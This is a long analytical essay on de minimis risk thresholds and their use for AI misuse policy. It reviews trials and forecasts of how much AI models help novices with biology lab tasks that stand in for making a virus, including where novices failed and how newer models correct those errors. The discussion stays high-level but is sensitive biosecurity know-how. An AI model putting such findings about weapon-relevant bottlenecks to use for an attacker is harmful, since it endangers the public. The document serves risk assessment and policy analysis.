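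The one-in-a-million threshold for acceptable risk started from a lifetime risk of 1 in 100 million, a figure that two cancer researchers, Mantel and Bryan, had published in 1961. Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, reports that when somebody asked Mantel how he had chosen that figure, he replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

In a 1973 notice, the FDA proposed Mantel and Bryan's figure, which it called arbitrary but conservative. In a 1977 notice, it raised the permitted risk a hundredfold, to one in a million. It explained in a 1979 notice that the old figure had been "unduly limiting," and that the permitted risk should be as high as possible without significantly increasing human cancer, so that useful drugs and additives could stay in use. The agency had found it difficult to choose between one in a million and one in 10,000, and took the more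 cautious number. In *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, Rodricks (2019) credits the proposal to Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief lawyer. Rodricks had discussed it with Hutt while working as a scientist at the agency.

So the figure was a compromise between safety and usefulness. It may have suited cattle drugs, but it wasn't based on a finding that risks below one in a million are trivial, and it gives no reason to use the same number for a different kind of harm.

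Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, found de minimis cut-offs across American regulation. The EPA does not require cleanup of an inactive waste site if a heavily exposed person's added lifetime cancer risk is below 1 in 1 million. The FDA uses the same number for carcinogenic additives that are exempt from the Delaney clause. OSHA's threshold for workplace carcinogens is far higher, at around 1 in 1,000, the same level used as an example of a significant risk in the Benzene case.

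All of these are risks to one person, regardless of how many others share the exposure. If 300 million people each bore a one-in-a-million risk of cancer, about 300 of them would get it. The gap between each person's risk and the total harm is wider for a catastrophe that strikes many people at once. If a pandemic had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and would kill 1 percent of humanity, each person's risk of dying from it would be one in a million, but the expected number of deaths would be about 8,000. Anyone who borrows the one-in-a-million convention for AI has to decide whether it applies to each person's risk or to the probability of the event.

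### A law that left no room for a cut-off

The EPA later tried to read a de minimis exception into the Delaney clause itself. In 1988 it listed four pesticides as carcinogens but still permitted them in processed foods such as raisins and tomato products, because it considered the risk negligible. It argued, sensibly, that strict enforcement could ban one pesticide while permitting a more dangerous one, because the clause covered a pesticide only if processing made it more concentrated than the law allowed in the raw crop.

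In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected the EPA's reading. Scientific witnesses had told Congress in the 1950s that nobody could determine a safe level for carcinogens, so Congress banned carcinogenic food additives altogether. The judges held that the EPA had no discretion once it found that a pesticide caused cancer, and that Congress would have to change the law if it was unwise.

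In 1996, Congress applied the de minimis position to pesticides. According to Turner (2011), the new law allowed no more than a one-in-a-million risk of cancer from residues in raw and processed food, but it did not amend the Delaney clause.

An equivalent law for AI would ban any model that gave measurable help in making a weapon, even if an attacker could get the same help from a textbook. As tests became more sensitive, the law would ban more models, even though none of them had become more dangerous.

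### Small risks that add up

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that no cut-off for ignoring very small risks belongs in a theory of how people should choose. Their main argument is a dilemma about what the cut-off applies to.

Suppose an official applies it to each risk separately. One AI release adds a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe, so she ignores it, and she does the same for the next. After 1,000 such releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

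1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 1/1,000.

If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the expected loss is about $10 billion. A decision-maker who ignores this risk leaves out that entire loss. When enough people are exposed to a very small risk, harm to at least one of them can become almost certain. In Lundgren and Stefánsson's example, many communities each ignore a tiny risk of death, and someone in at least one of them will almost certainly die.

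Adding up the risks of successive releases assumes that each release adds its own risk. If the same few attackers would have been equally happy with any of the models, later releases add less. Developers can easily miss how these risks accumulate if they measure a model's marginal risk against the models already available, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

Now suppose the official applies the cut-off to all the releases together. The total risk is 1 in 1,000, well above one in a million, so she takes it seriously. But the rule was supposed to save effort, and working out the total would require more of it. She would have to know how many models companies will release in the coming years, how capable they will be, and what other technologies attackers will have by then. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that no ordinary decision-maker can know such things.

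A compromise is to set a risk budget. A regulator could tolerate a total risk of 1 in 10,000 over ten years, guess that there will be 1,000 releases, and allow each a risk of 1 in 10 million. If releases came faster than expected, it could tighten the limit. This takes only a rough forecast of the number of releases, so the need for knowledge is a less serious problem in practice than it first appears. However, a regulator with a budget is counting small risks and deciding how many to accept, which Lundgren and Stefánsson treat as a different matter from ignoring them.

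They also object to completely ignoring even a single small risk. Suppose two paints for a playground are identical except that one contains a chemical that might cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. Under a strict cut-off, the paints count as equally good, although the one without the chemical is plainly better. Similarly, an official who has dismissed a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss has no reason to consider a $100,000 filter that would remove it, even though the filter would prevent $10 million in expected harm, or 100 times its cost.

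### Whether a cut-off is more than a shortcut

Adler argues that an ideal official, with unlimited time and intelligence and a wish to do the most good, would weigh every outcome by its probability, as under the cost-benefit position. The weight would shrink as the outcome became less likely, but it would never suddenly drop to zero. The same is true for an ideal official who cares only about health. Adler concludes that the case for a cut-off must rest on the limits of real officials, who cannot examine everything.

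He accepts that some cut-offs may be justified as shortcuts, but says nobody has a good method for telling which ones save enough effort to outweigh the errors they cause. He also doubts that cut-offs do much to restrain careless or biased officials, because the risk estimate that puts a case above or below the cut-off is often open to dispute. An AI company that assessed its own model against a cut-off would have the same freedom to choose an estimate that puts the model on either side.

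Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defend the principle as a useful way to handle risk in practice. They note that the debate has relied largely on probabilities, whereas some risk analysts treat uncertainty as central to the concept of risk.

A knowledge threshold would let an official ignore a risk only if strong evidence shows that it is small. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) responded to Aven and Seif by clarifying their own original dilemma. Better knowledge doesn't remove the dilemma. If careful research established that each of 1,000 releases added a one-in-a-million risk, the total would still be about 1 in 1,000. But a knowledge threshold would at least stop people from treating a risk as small when they have no idea how large it is.

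### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Smith thinks it can be rational to ignore some risks even when considering them would take no effort. But he doesn't define those risks by their probability, partly because anyone can divide a risk into parts small enough to ignore. Suppose a homeowner wants to drill into a wall that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, and risks below 1 in 15,000 may be ignored. The homeowner has to take asbestos seriously, but if he lists blue and brown asbestos separately, at 1 in 20,000 each, he may ignore both. An AI developer could divide the risk of misuse in the same way by assessing one pathogen at a time.

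Smith's other example is a lottery in which an innocent person dies if one marked ticket comes out of a barrel. With enough tickets, this death is less likely than a fatal accident on a short drive. Smith would drive to the pharmacy to fetch painkillers for a friend, but he would not run the lottery to get them, however many tickets it had.

Smith explains the difference by arguing that a fatal accident would be abnormal, meaning it would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes or a driver who lost consciousness. The marked ticket could be drawn without any such explanation, since some ticket must be drawn. Smith therefore proposes that people may ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough and weigh the rest by their probabilities. People can then no longer ignore a whole risk by dividing it into parts, because "blue or brown asbestos" is as abnormal as whichever of the two would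 need less explanation.

Small risks can still add up to a large one, which Smith acknowledges is a problem for his account. Suppose 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, which will collapse if any of them fails, and engineers have checked each one. The failure of any particular support would be abnormal, and on Smith's account the failure of at least one is just as abnormal, so a resident may ignore the risk of collapse. But suppose also that each support has a 1 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance of a collapse is then about 18 percent. Likewise, if an attack would be similarly abnormal after each of 1,000 AI releases, Smith's account would let a regulator ignore the combined risk from all the releases as well as the risk from each one.

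*In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* is Smith's reply to three objections that Lundgren and Stefánsson raised against this account. One was the playground paint case discussed earlier. Smith suggests using ordinary expected value to break ties, so that someone who is otherwise indifferent picks the safer paint. This supports adding a filter that is free, but if the filter costs anything at all, there is no tie to break and a developer may skip it.

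Another objection is that abnormal conditions can be cheap to treat, including some, such as Lyme disease, that may cause no clear symptoms early on. Smith replies that whether a condition is abnormal depends on the evidence. A person may have to consider Lyme disease after a tick bite or a rash, but he thinks someone planning a trip may ignore it if there is no such sign.

The last objection was that Smith's account lets people ignore terrible outcomes. He agrees, and thinks ignoring them is sometimes right. For example, a shopper may choose the nearer grocery store even though the route passes diplomatic buildings, where a collision with an envoy's car could conceivably disrupt negotiations and lead to nuclear war.

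### Small risks and unknown risks

The critics' example of a terrible outcome was dangerous levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in building materials. Smith's answer is helpful for AI. If people know only that the materials release little radon on average, they are not entitled to ignore the possibility of a high level in one batch, because it would not need a special explanation. If inspectors have thoroughly tested that batch and cleared it, a high level would need explaining, and people may be entitled to ignore the possibility.

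Carter and Peterson consider a risk estimated at one in a billion, where there is only a 1 percent chance that the estimate is right. They think it would be ridiculous to call that risk de minimis, but they find it hard to say how the two numbers should combine. Multiplying them gives 1 in 100 billion, so the less anyone knew about a risk, the smaller it would seem. With separate cut-offs for the risk and for confidence in the estimate, a larger risk can be ignored while a far smaller one can't, because confidence in the smaller estimate falls just short.

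Averaging over the possibilities avoids the absurd result of multiplying. If there is a 99 percent chance that the risk is 1 in a billion and a 1 percent chance that it is 1 in 1,000, the overall probability is about 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the estimate is wrong. The calculation still depends on someone's guess about how wrong the estimate could be.

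Hong and colleagues' null result leaves the size of the misuse risk unknown. Their study covered novices using mid-2025 models, so it does not directly test the risk from a newer model and whoever might misuse it. To show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below the usual cut-off, researchers would need about 3 million participants, none of whom succeeded. *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* argues that risk assessment mainly means estimating the size of a risk, which a significance test does not do by itself.

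Some people have proposed treating a risk as de minimis if nobody could later establish whether it had caused harm. Lundgren and Stefánsson reject this with an example from the philosopher Hansson. Three chemicals each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point, the first from almost zero, the second from 1 percent and the third from 10 percent. Each kills about five in 1,000 people. Those deaths are obvious where almost nobody would otherwise have died, but can't be distinguished from ordinary variation where 100 would have died anyway. The chemicals are equally dangerous, but researchers are more likely to detect the deaths when the background death rate is low.

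People can still dismiss some speculative risks as far-fetched without estimating their probability. Adler describes how the FDA does something similar with ordinary poisons. It divides the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals by a safety factor, typically 100, and treats the result as reasonably certain to be safe, without calculating a probability. An official can likewise dismiss a forecast that a chess program will help someone build a biological weapon, because nobody can describe how it would.

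More evidence supports the forecast about advanced language models, including their scores on written tests and developers' inability to rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices. An attack may still be very unlikely, but anyone who calls the risk de minimis is making a claim about its size and should support it with some evidence, such as thorough tests of the particular model with its safeguards in place. A critic who says only that nobody has shown the risk to be large is relying on the evidence-first position.

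## What null results on AI misuse rule out

Hong and colleagues reported a null result. How much it supports any of the four positions depends on how large an effect their trial could have missed.

### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most of them work for Active Site, a nonprofit that tests how AI affects work in biology. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, about four-fifths of them undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in using AI models. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the separate filters that companies use to catch dangerous requests.

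Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The main measure was the share who completed three core tasks, which together stand in for the process of making a virus but used harmless materials. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Roughly, the interval contains the true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, so the models may have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

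The other measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks in the trial. On the task with the clearest difference, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7 percent against 62.5 percent) and significant. This one significant result is fairly weak evidence, because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. But the AI group also finished this task about six days sooner, and when the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

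Hong and colleagues then combined the five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85 percent probability of at least some benefit. (The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after the fact because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. The estimate also concerns single tasks, and an attacker who gets further through a procedure without finishing it has no weapon. Hong and colleagues think people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually, which is plausible, but the trial ended too soon to tell.

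Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect." That is a fair summary as long as it specifies what size of effect counts as large.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. If those rates were right, a trial with about 75 people in each group would have a 90 percent chance of finding a significant difference.

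The tasks were much harder than expected. Only nine people in the trial completed the core sequence, and with so few successes even a real difference is hard to distinguish from luck. The researchers recalculated the trial's power using the internet group's actual success rate and expressed the possible effects as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would raise a success rate of 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, and about a 73 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which would raise it to about 17 percent.

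If the models had doubled a novice's odds, a trial like this would still have produced a null result nearly two-thirds of the time.

These figures make it possible to work out how far the null result should change someone's mind. Suppose a person starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that the models triple the odds of success and that they have no effect. If they triple the odds, the chance of a null result is 1 − 0.73, or 27 percent. If they have no effect, it is 95 percent, because the test gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. After the null result, the probability that the models triple the odds is

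0.27 / (0.27 + 0.95) ≈ 0.22.

Belief in the larger effect falls from 50 percent to about 22 percent. For an odds ratio of 2, the chance of a null result is 64 percent, so the same calculation gives

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40.

The null result lowers belief in a doubling only from 50 percent to 40 percent. Someone who started at 10 percent would end at about 3 percent for a tripling and 7 percent for a doubling. The exact test that Hong and colleagues used has a false alarm rate slightly below 5 percent in small samples, which hardly changes these numbers. If the trial had achieved its planned power, a null result would have cut a 50 percent belief in the effect the planners expected to below 10 percent.

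The calculation uses only the fact that the difference was not significant, but the actual counts are more informative. Given that nine people succeeded, the chance that exactly four were in the AI group is about 1 in 4 if the models have no effect, 1 in 10 if they double the odds, and 1 in 25 if they triple them. Starting from even odds again, belief in a doubling falls to about 30 percent and belief in a tripling to about 14 percent. The main result is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than "not significant" suggests, though the gains on the smaller steps are evidence in the other direction.

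Both versions of the calculation compare a single effect size with no effect. A real forecaster would assign probability to many possible effect sizes. The null result would shift probability from large effects towards small ones, but it would barely help distinguish a small effect from zero.

### Testing for a difference and testing for a limit

Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a benefit from AI. In this kind of test, researchers assume there is no effect and reject that assumption only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. A regulator who wants to know whether a model is safe enough would start from the opposite assumption, that the effect is at least as large as some stated limit, and reject it only if the data count strongly against it. Makers of generic drugs face this second kind of test. They have to show that any difference from the original drug falls within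 set limits, and finding no significant difference in a small study is not enough.

The 95 percent interval for the trial's risk ratio ends at 2.62, so the result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not triple the success rate for novices like these, but it does not rule out a doubling. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of the larger uplift that future trials might find. This trial is evidence against a gain that large, because from a base of 6.6 percent it would mean a risk ratio above 3.

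A tighter limit needs many more people. If about 6.6 percent of novices succeed and AI makes no difference, then by a rough calculation a trial would need around 500 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of showing that the risk ratio is below 2, and around 1,500 in each group to have the same chance of showing that it is below 1.5. Easier tasks would reduce these numbers because more people would succeed, but would resemble an attack less closely.

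The choice of test also determines who bears the burden of proof. If a null result in a test for a difference were enough to clear a model, a developer would benefit from running a small or careless trial, since a study with low power nearly always finds no significant difference. If the developer instead had to show that uplift fell below a limit, such a trial would leave the interval around the estimate too wide, and the model would fail. Sachs's worry about strategic ignorance therefore applies to how a study is designed as well as to whether anyone runs it.

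Statistics cannot determine how large an increase in novices' success would be tolerable. Whether a doubling would be tolerable depends on the other parts of marginal risk, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

### Older null results and a study that found large uplift

Two well-known null results date from 2024, when models were much weaker. In *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation*, OpenAI had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answer questions about the stages of an attack, some using only the internet and others using GPT-4 as well. With GPT-4, the experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students 0.25 points higher, but OpenAI treated neither difference as significant. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, RAND, a research organization that often advises the U.S.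 government, had 36 people with varying expertise plan attacks on paper. Scores were slightly higher with one model and slightly lower with another, but neither difference was significant.

RAND's participants used public models that sometimes refused to help, while OpenAI gave its participants a research version that refused less often. So the RAND result partly reflects the safeguards of the time. The plans in the RAND study were also poor with or without AI. When nearly everyone fails, comparing two groups is unlikely to reveal a difference, a problem that Hong and colleagues also met later.

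*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), from the same month as Hong and colleagues' paper, found a large effect. Novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who had AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with AI also beat the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

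Some of the multiplier comes from a low starting point. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, puts accuracy at about 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it, so the novices still got most answers wrong. (The ratio of those rounded rates is about 3.4, so the 4.16 figure presumably comes from a statistical model.) The study was also small. Ten participants without a science background answered the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and another 47 with programming experience did the longer coding problems, usually one each. A few participants found some of the questions posted online. These limitations don't make an effect that large likely to be due to chance, but they leave considerable doubt about how far the number applies to other people and problems.

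The two 2026 studies used largely the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so progress in AI can't explain why their results differ. It may well explain part of the difference between Zhang and colleagues' result and the null results of 2024.

A better explanation is that the studies measured different things. Someone answering a question on a computer can copy a correct answer from a model without understanding it. In the laboratory, they have to recognize which advice is relevant, carry it out by hand, and notice when something has gone wrong. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. The studies also scored success differently. Zhang and colleagues could average over many answers, while Hong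 and colleagues' main measure gave no credit for completing only two of the three core tasks.

Novices also got less out of the models than they could have. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models on their own often scored higher than novices working with them. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what went wrong in an experiment. Using AI more would not necessarily have helped, because those who used it heavily did no better on the one task where the researchers could check.

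Results from smaller trials are mixed. Hong and colleagues note that earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer or covered only a short period. Zhang and colleagues mention Anthropic's trials, in which novices with AI did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the main results and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

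### Why the novices failed

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a later study in which researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio reviewed the trial participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The study makes it harder to defend the view that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. If that view is right, the null result might hold for some time, because better written advice would not improve anyone's manual skill.

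One of the three core tasks had two stages. Participants first had to choose the right components and method, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then put the components together by hand. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct, but only 12 people completed the task. On those figures, about four in five people who knew what to do failed to do it, which looks like a lack of manual skill.

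Rodriguez and colleagues, however, found from the notebooks that many of the 56 people had requested the right components along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a combination that could not have worked, and another four used the right components with the wrong method. That left 29 people whose approach could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41 percent) did.

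Much of the failure therefore came before the manual work began, partly because the models often gave incorrect advice at that stage, especially when a novice's question was vague or left out something important. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better.

Suppose newer models had put all 60 people on a workable approach and 41 percent of them had then succeeded. About 25 people would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This is an upper bound, because the 29 who found a workable approach may have been more careful or able than the others, who might have failed later anyway. Even among the 29, more than half did not finish, so manual skill was still an obstacle, though a smaller one than it appeared from the original figures.

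SecureBio researchers have also questioned how much a lack of manual skill protects against misuse in general. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish basic laboratory skills, which they say people can learn in weeks or months, from the judgment needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They argue that people who talk about "tacit knowledge," or know-how that is hard to write down, often treat the two as one large barrier, when the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. As evidence, they cite the many thousands of students who learn such skills every year.

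The trial only partly supports them. More than half of the internet group completed one task that the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But after about 150 hours in a fully equipped laboratory, only nine of the 153 participants had completed all three core tasks. The participants also had nobody to correct them, whereas students normally learn from teachers.

### How quickly a null result goes out of date

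The participants failed partly because of bad advice from mid-2025 models. Model advice has since improved, so the result is weaker evidence about a model released now.

Computer-based tests suggest the improvement is substantial. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model in a 2026 comparison outperformed the median human expert on all three tasks. One task involved design work similar to the step at which many novices failed. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a later OpenAI model beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four sets of biology questions.

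But strong scores on computer-based tests were also why many people expected the 2025 trial to find more uplift than it did. People could make the same mistake again, and some recent evidence suggests that AI remains weaker at the laboratory bench than on written tests. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 decisions from real laboratory records and asked AI agents what the scientists should do next. The two best agents, which used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 40 percent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints improved their answers, so they seem to have had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,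 which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

A novice following a known procedure has fewer decisions to make than a scientist designing new experiments, so the LabBench scores may understate how much current models would help in a repeat of the trial. Only a repeat could settle this, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described a study with more advanced models as future work. They expected that it could find greater uplift.

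For now, the result is best used as a baseline for later trials. Experts had disagreed about how often novices would succeed with the internet alone, and the trial found that the rate was low for this set of tasks. If 20 percent of people using current models succeeded in a later trial with similar tasks and participants, it would be much easier to attribute the higher rate to AI.

### People and settings the trials leave out

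The trial tested whether AI could help novices working alone. METR stresses in its article that this is only one way AI might contribute to an attack, and that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than undergraduates, and success at something new is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

People with some training may gain more from AI than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that they can ask more precise questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. Consistent with this, experts in OpenAI's 2024 study gained more on average than students, though neither gain was statistically significant. But experts also have less to learn, and a trial with only novices can't show which factor matters more. Such a trial would also miss the effect if AI mainly helped people who were already close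 to being able to carry out an attack.

There is some evidence about trained people, but nearly all of it comes from tasks done on paper. In a 2026 Anthropic trial with 33 participants, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning task with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, a significant difference. Reviewers judged none of the plans fully workable.

Anthropic also tested its Claude Mythos 5.1 model on a defensive problem, protecting a crop against an engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them experts on plant disease, each worked with a specialist in using AI models. The graders could not reliably tell the experts' plans from the others, and the best team without a plant disease expert outscored one of the teams that had one. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. The results suggest that AI can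 make up for much of a missing specialty when the user already has broad training. But no team worked without AI, so the exercise did not measure uplift, and no team had to make its plan work in a laboratory.

In other tests of the same model, Anthropic asked staff with scientific training to design a dangerous agent, and reviewers rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible. The model tended to be too optimistic and sometimes presented guesses as figures. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors, while the others carried them into their plans. Much the same happened to the novices in 2025, who were much less educated and used a far weaker model.

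Conditions in the 2025 trial were also easier than those of a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so participants avoided some of the hardest parts. But participants could not ask another person for help, study at home, or continue after eight weeks. Because both groups worked under the same conditions, these differences affect the measured uplift only if AI helps more, or less, with the parts the trial left out. For example, AI might help more with planning and organizing a long project than with the manual work, in which case the trial would understate its value to an attacker.

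Automation may also change how much manual skill an attacker needs. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a system in Shanghai in which AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with breakdowns, and the demonstrations did not involve living cells or animals. Turner notes that the work does not show that a novice could do anything dangerous with such a system, or measure how much the system would help a novice. Such systems may still make trials in which everyone works by hand a poorer guide to what people can do with AI.

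A trial estimates AI's average effect on its participants, while the risk of misuse depends on a few unusual people. An attacker may be more persistent than a paid volunteer, or better at getting useful answers from a model. If AI made a decisive difference to one person in a thousand, a trial with 77 people in the AI group would probably not include such a person, and if it did, one extra success would look like chance.

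## How much weight forecasts of AI misuse deserve

Trials with novices leave out experts, teams and unusually determined attackers, so anyone deciding what to do about a new model has to rely partly on forecasts. A prediction about next year's test scores can be checked within a year. A prediction that a man-made pandemic has a 1 in 300 chance of starting in 2028 matters more for deciding on safeguards, but it may never be testable.

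### The objection that nobody can estimate such risks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor think an unfounded estimate doesn't provide one.

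Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe three ways for a forecaster to justify a probability. The first is to use past events, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is much like extinction caused by AI. The second is to use a theory. Scientists can calculate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgment, and judgments differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants spent months trying to change each other's minds. Afterward, a quarter of the AI experts still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. The median among superforecasters, who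 are people with a record of accurate predictions, was 0.38 percent.

A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster is accurate about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One always reports it exactly, while the other never gives a figure below 1 percent, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Such events barely affect her score, so it would take around 100 million forecasts to show that she was worse under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

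Forecasts of biological misuse have the same problem. Suppose one person puts the annual chance of a man-made pandemic at 0.3 percent and another puts it at 0.03 percent. Each year without one favors the lower figure by only about 1.003 to 1, so it would take about 1,100 such years in a row to favor it by 20 to 1.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. One common scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on forecasters who give zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to take up forecasting. There are reasons to expect underestimates too, but Narayanan and Kapoor set those aside because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their estimates. This applies the evidence-first position to probabilities. Someone who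 thinks developers must show that their systems are safe could agree that the estimates are unreliable and conclude that developers haven't shown this.

Misuse is also easier to study than extinction, because terrorists have attempted biological attacks before, laboratories have had accidents, and a trial can measure part of what a model contributes. But the number of people who would attempt an attack with a model's help is still a guess, and any error in that guess carries over into the overall probability. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on particular tests, because forecasters can build a meaningful track record on them.

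### Deciding without a number

An official's decision can imply an estimate of a risk even if she refuses to make one. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion attack. On the cost-benefit position, rejecting it makes sense only if the annual chance of the attack is below 1 in 5,000. An official who rejects it is acting as if the chance were that low, but others can't criticize that figure unless she states it.

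Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. In a comment on the essay at their blog, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asks how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

These replies have limits. An official might reject the safeguard without estimating the risk at all, because she thinks the state has no right to impose it on weak evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor would also prefer policies that suit a wide range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Better outbreak surveillance might qualify, since natural diseases already justify much of it. But an expensive safeguard that only works against AI misuse is worth having only if the risk is substantial, so officials can't sensibly choose one without some idea of how large the risk is.

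Giving up on probabilities can also make decisions worse. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) describes policymakers who respond to uncertainty about AI by turning to war games, worst cases and even science fiction. Such scenarios may help officials prepare, but if they have no idea how likely each one is, they may spend the most money on the most vivid ones.

A more practical complaint is that a probability alone doesn't help anyone choose what to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a forecast that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening, from which an official can learn little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Forecasters can address this by giving two probabilities, one with the action and one without it.

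### Seventy-seven forecasts of one trial

Hong and colleagues' trial offered a rare chance to test forecasters on a question close to misuse. Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices in each of the trial's groups would complete the three core tasks (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

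| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median of the superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of the virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The groups were small and none of the differences between them was statistically significant, so this ranking is only suggestive. But the typical member of every group overestimated how well novices would do, and the typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the novices' success rate.

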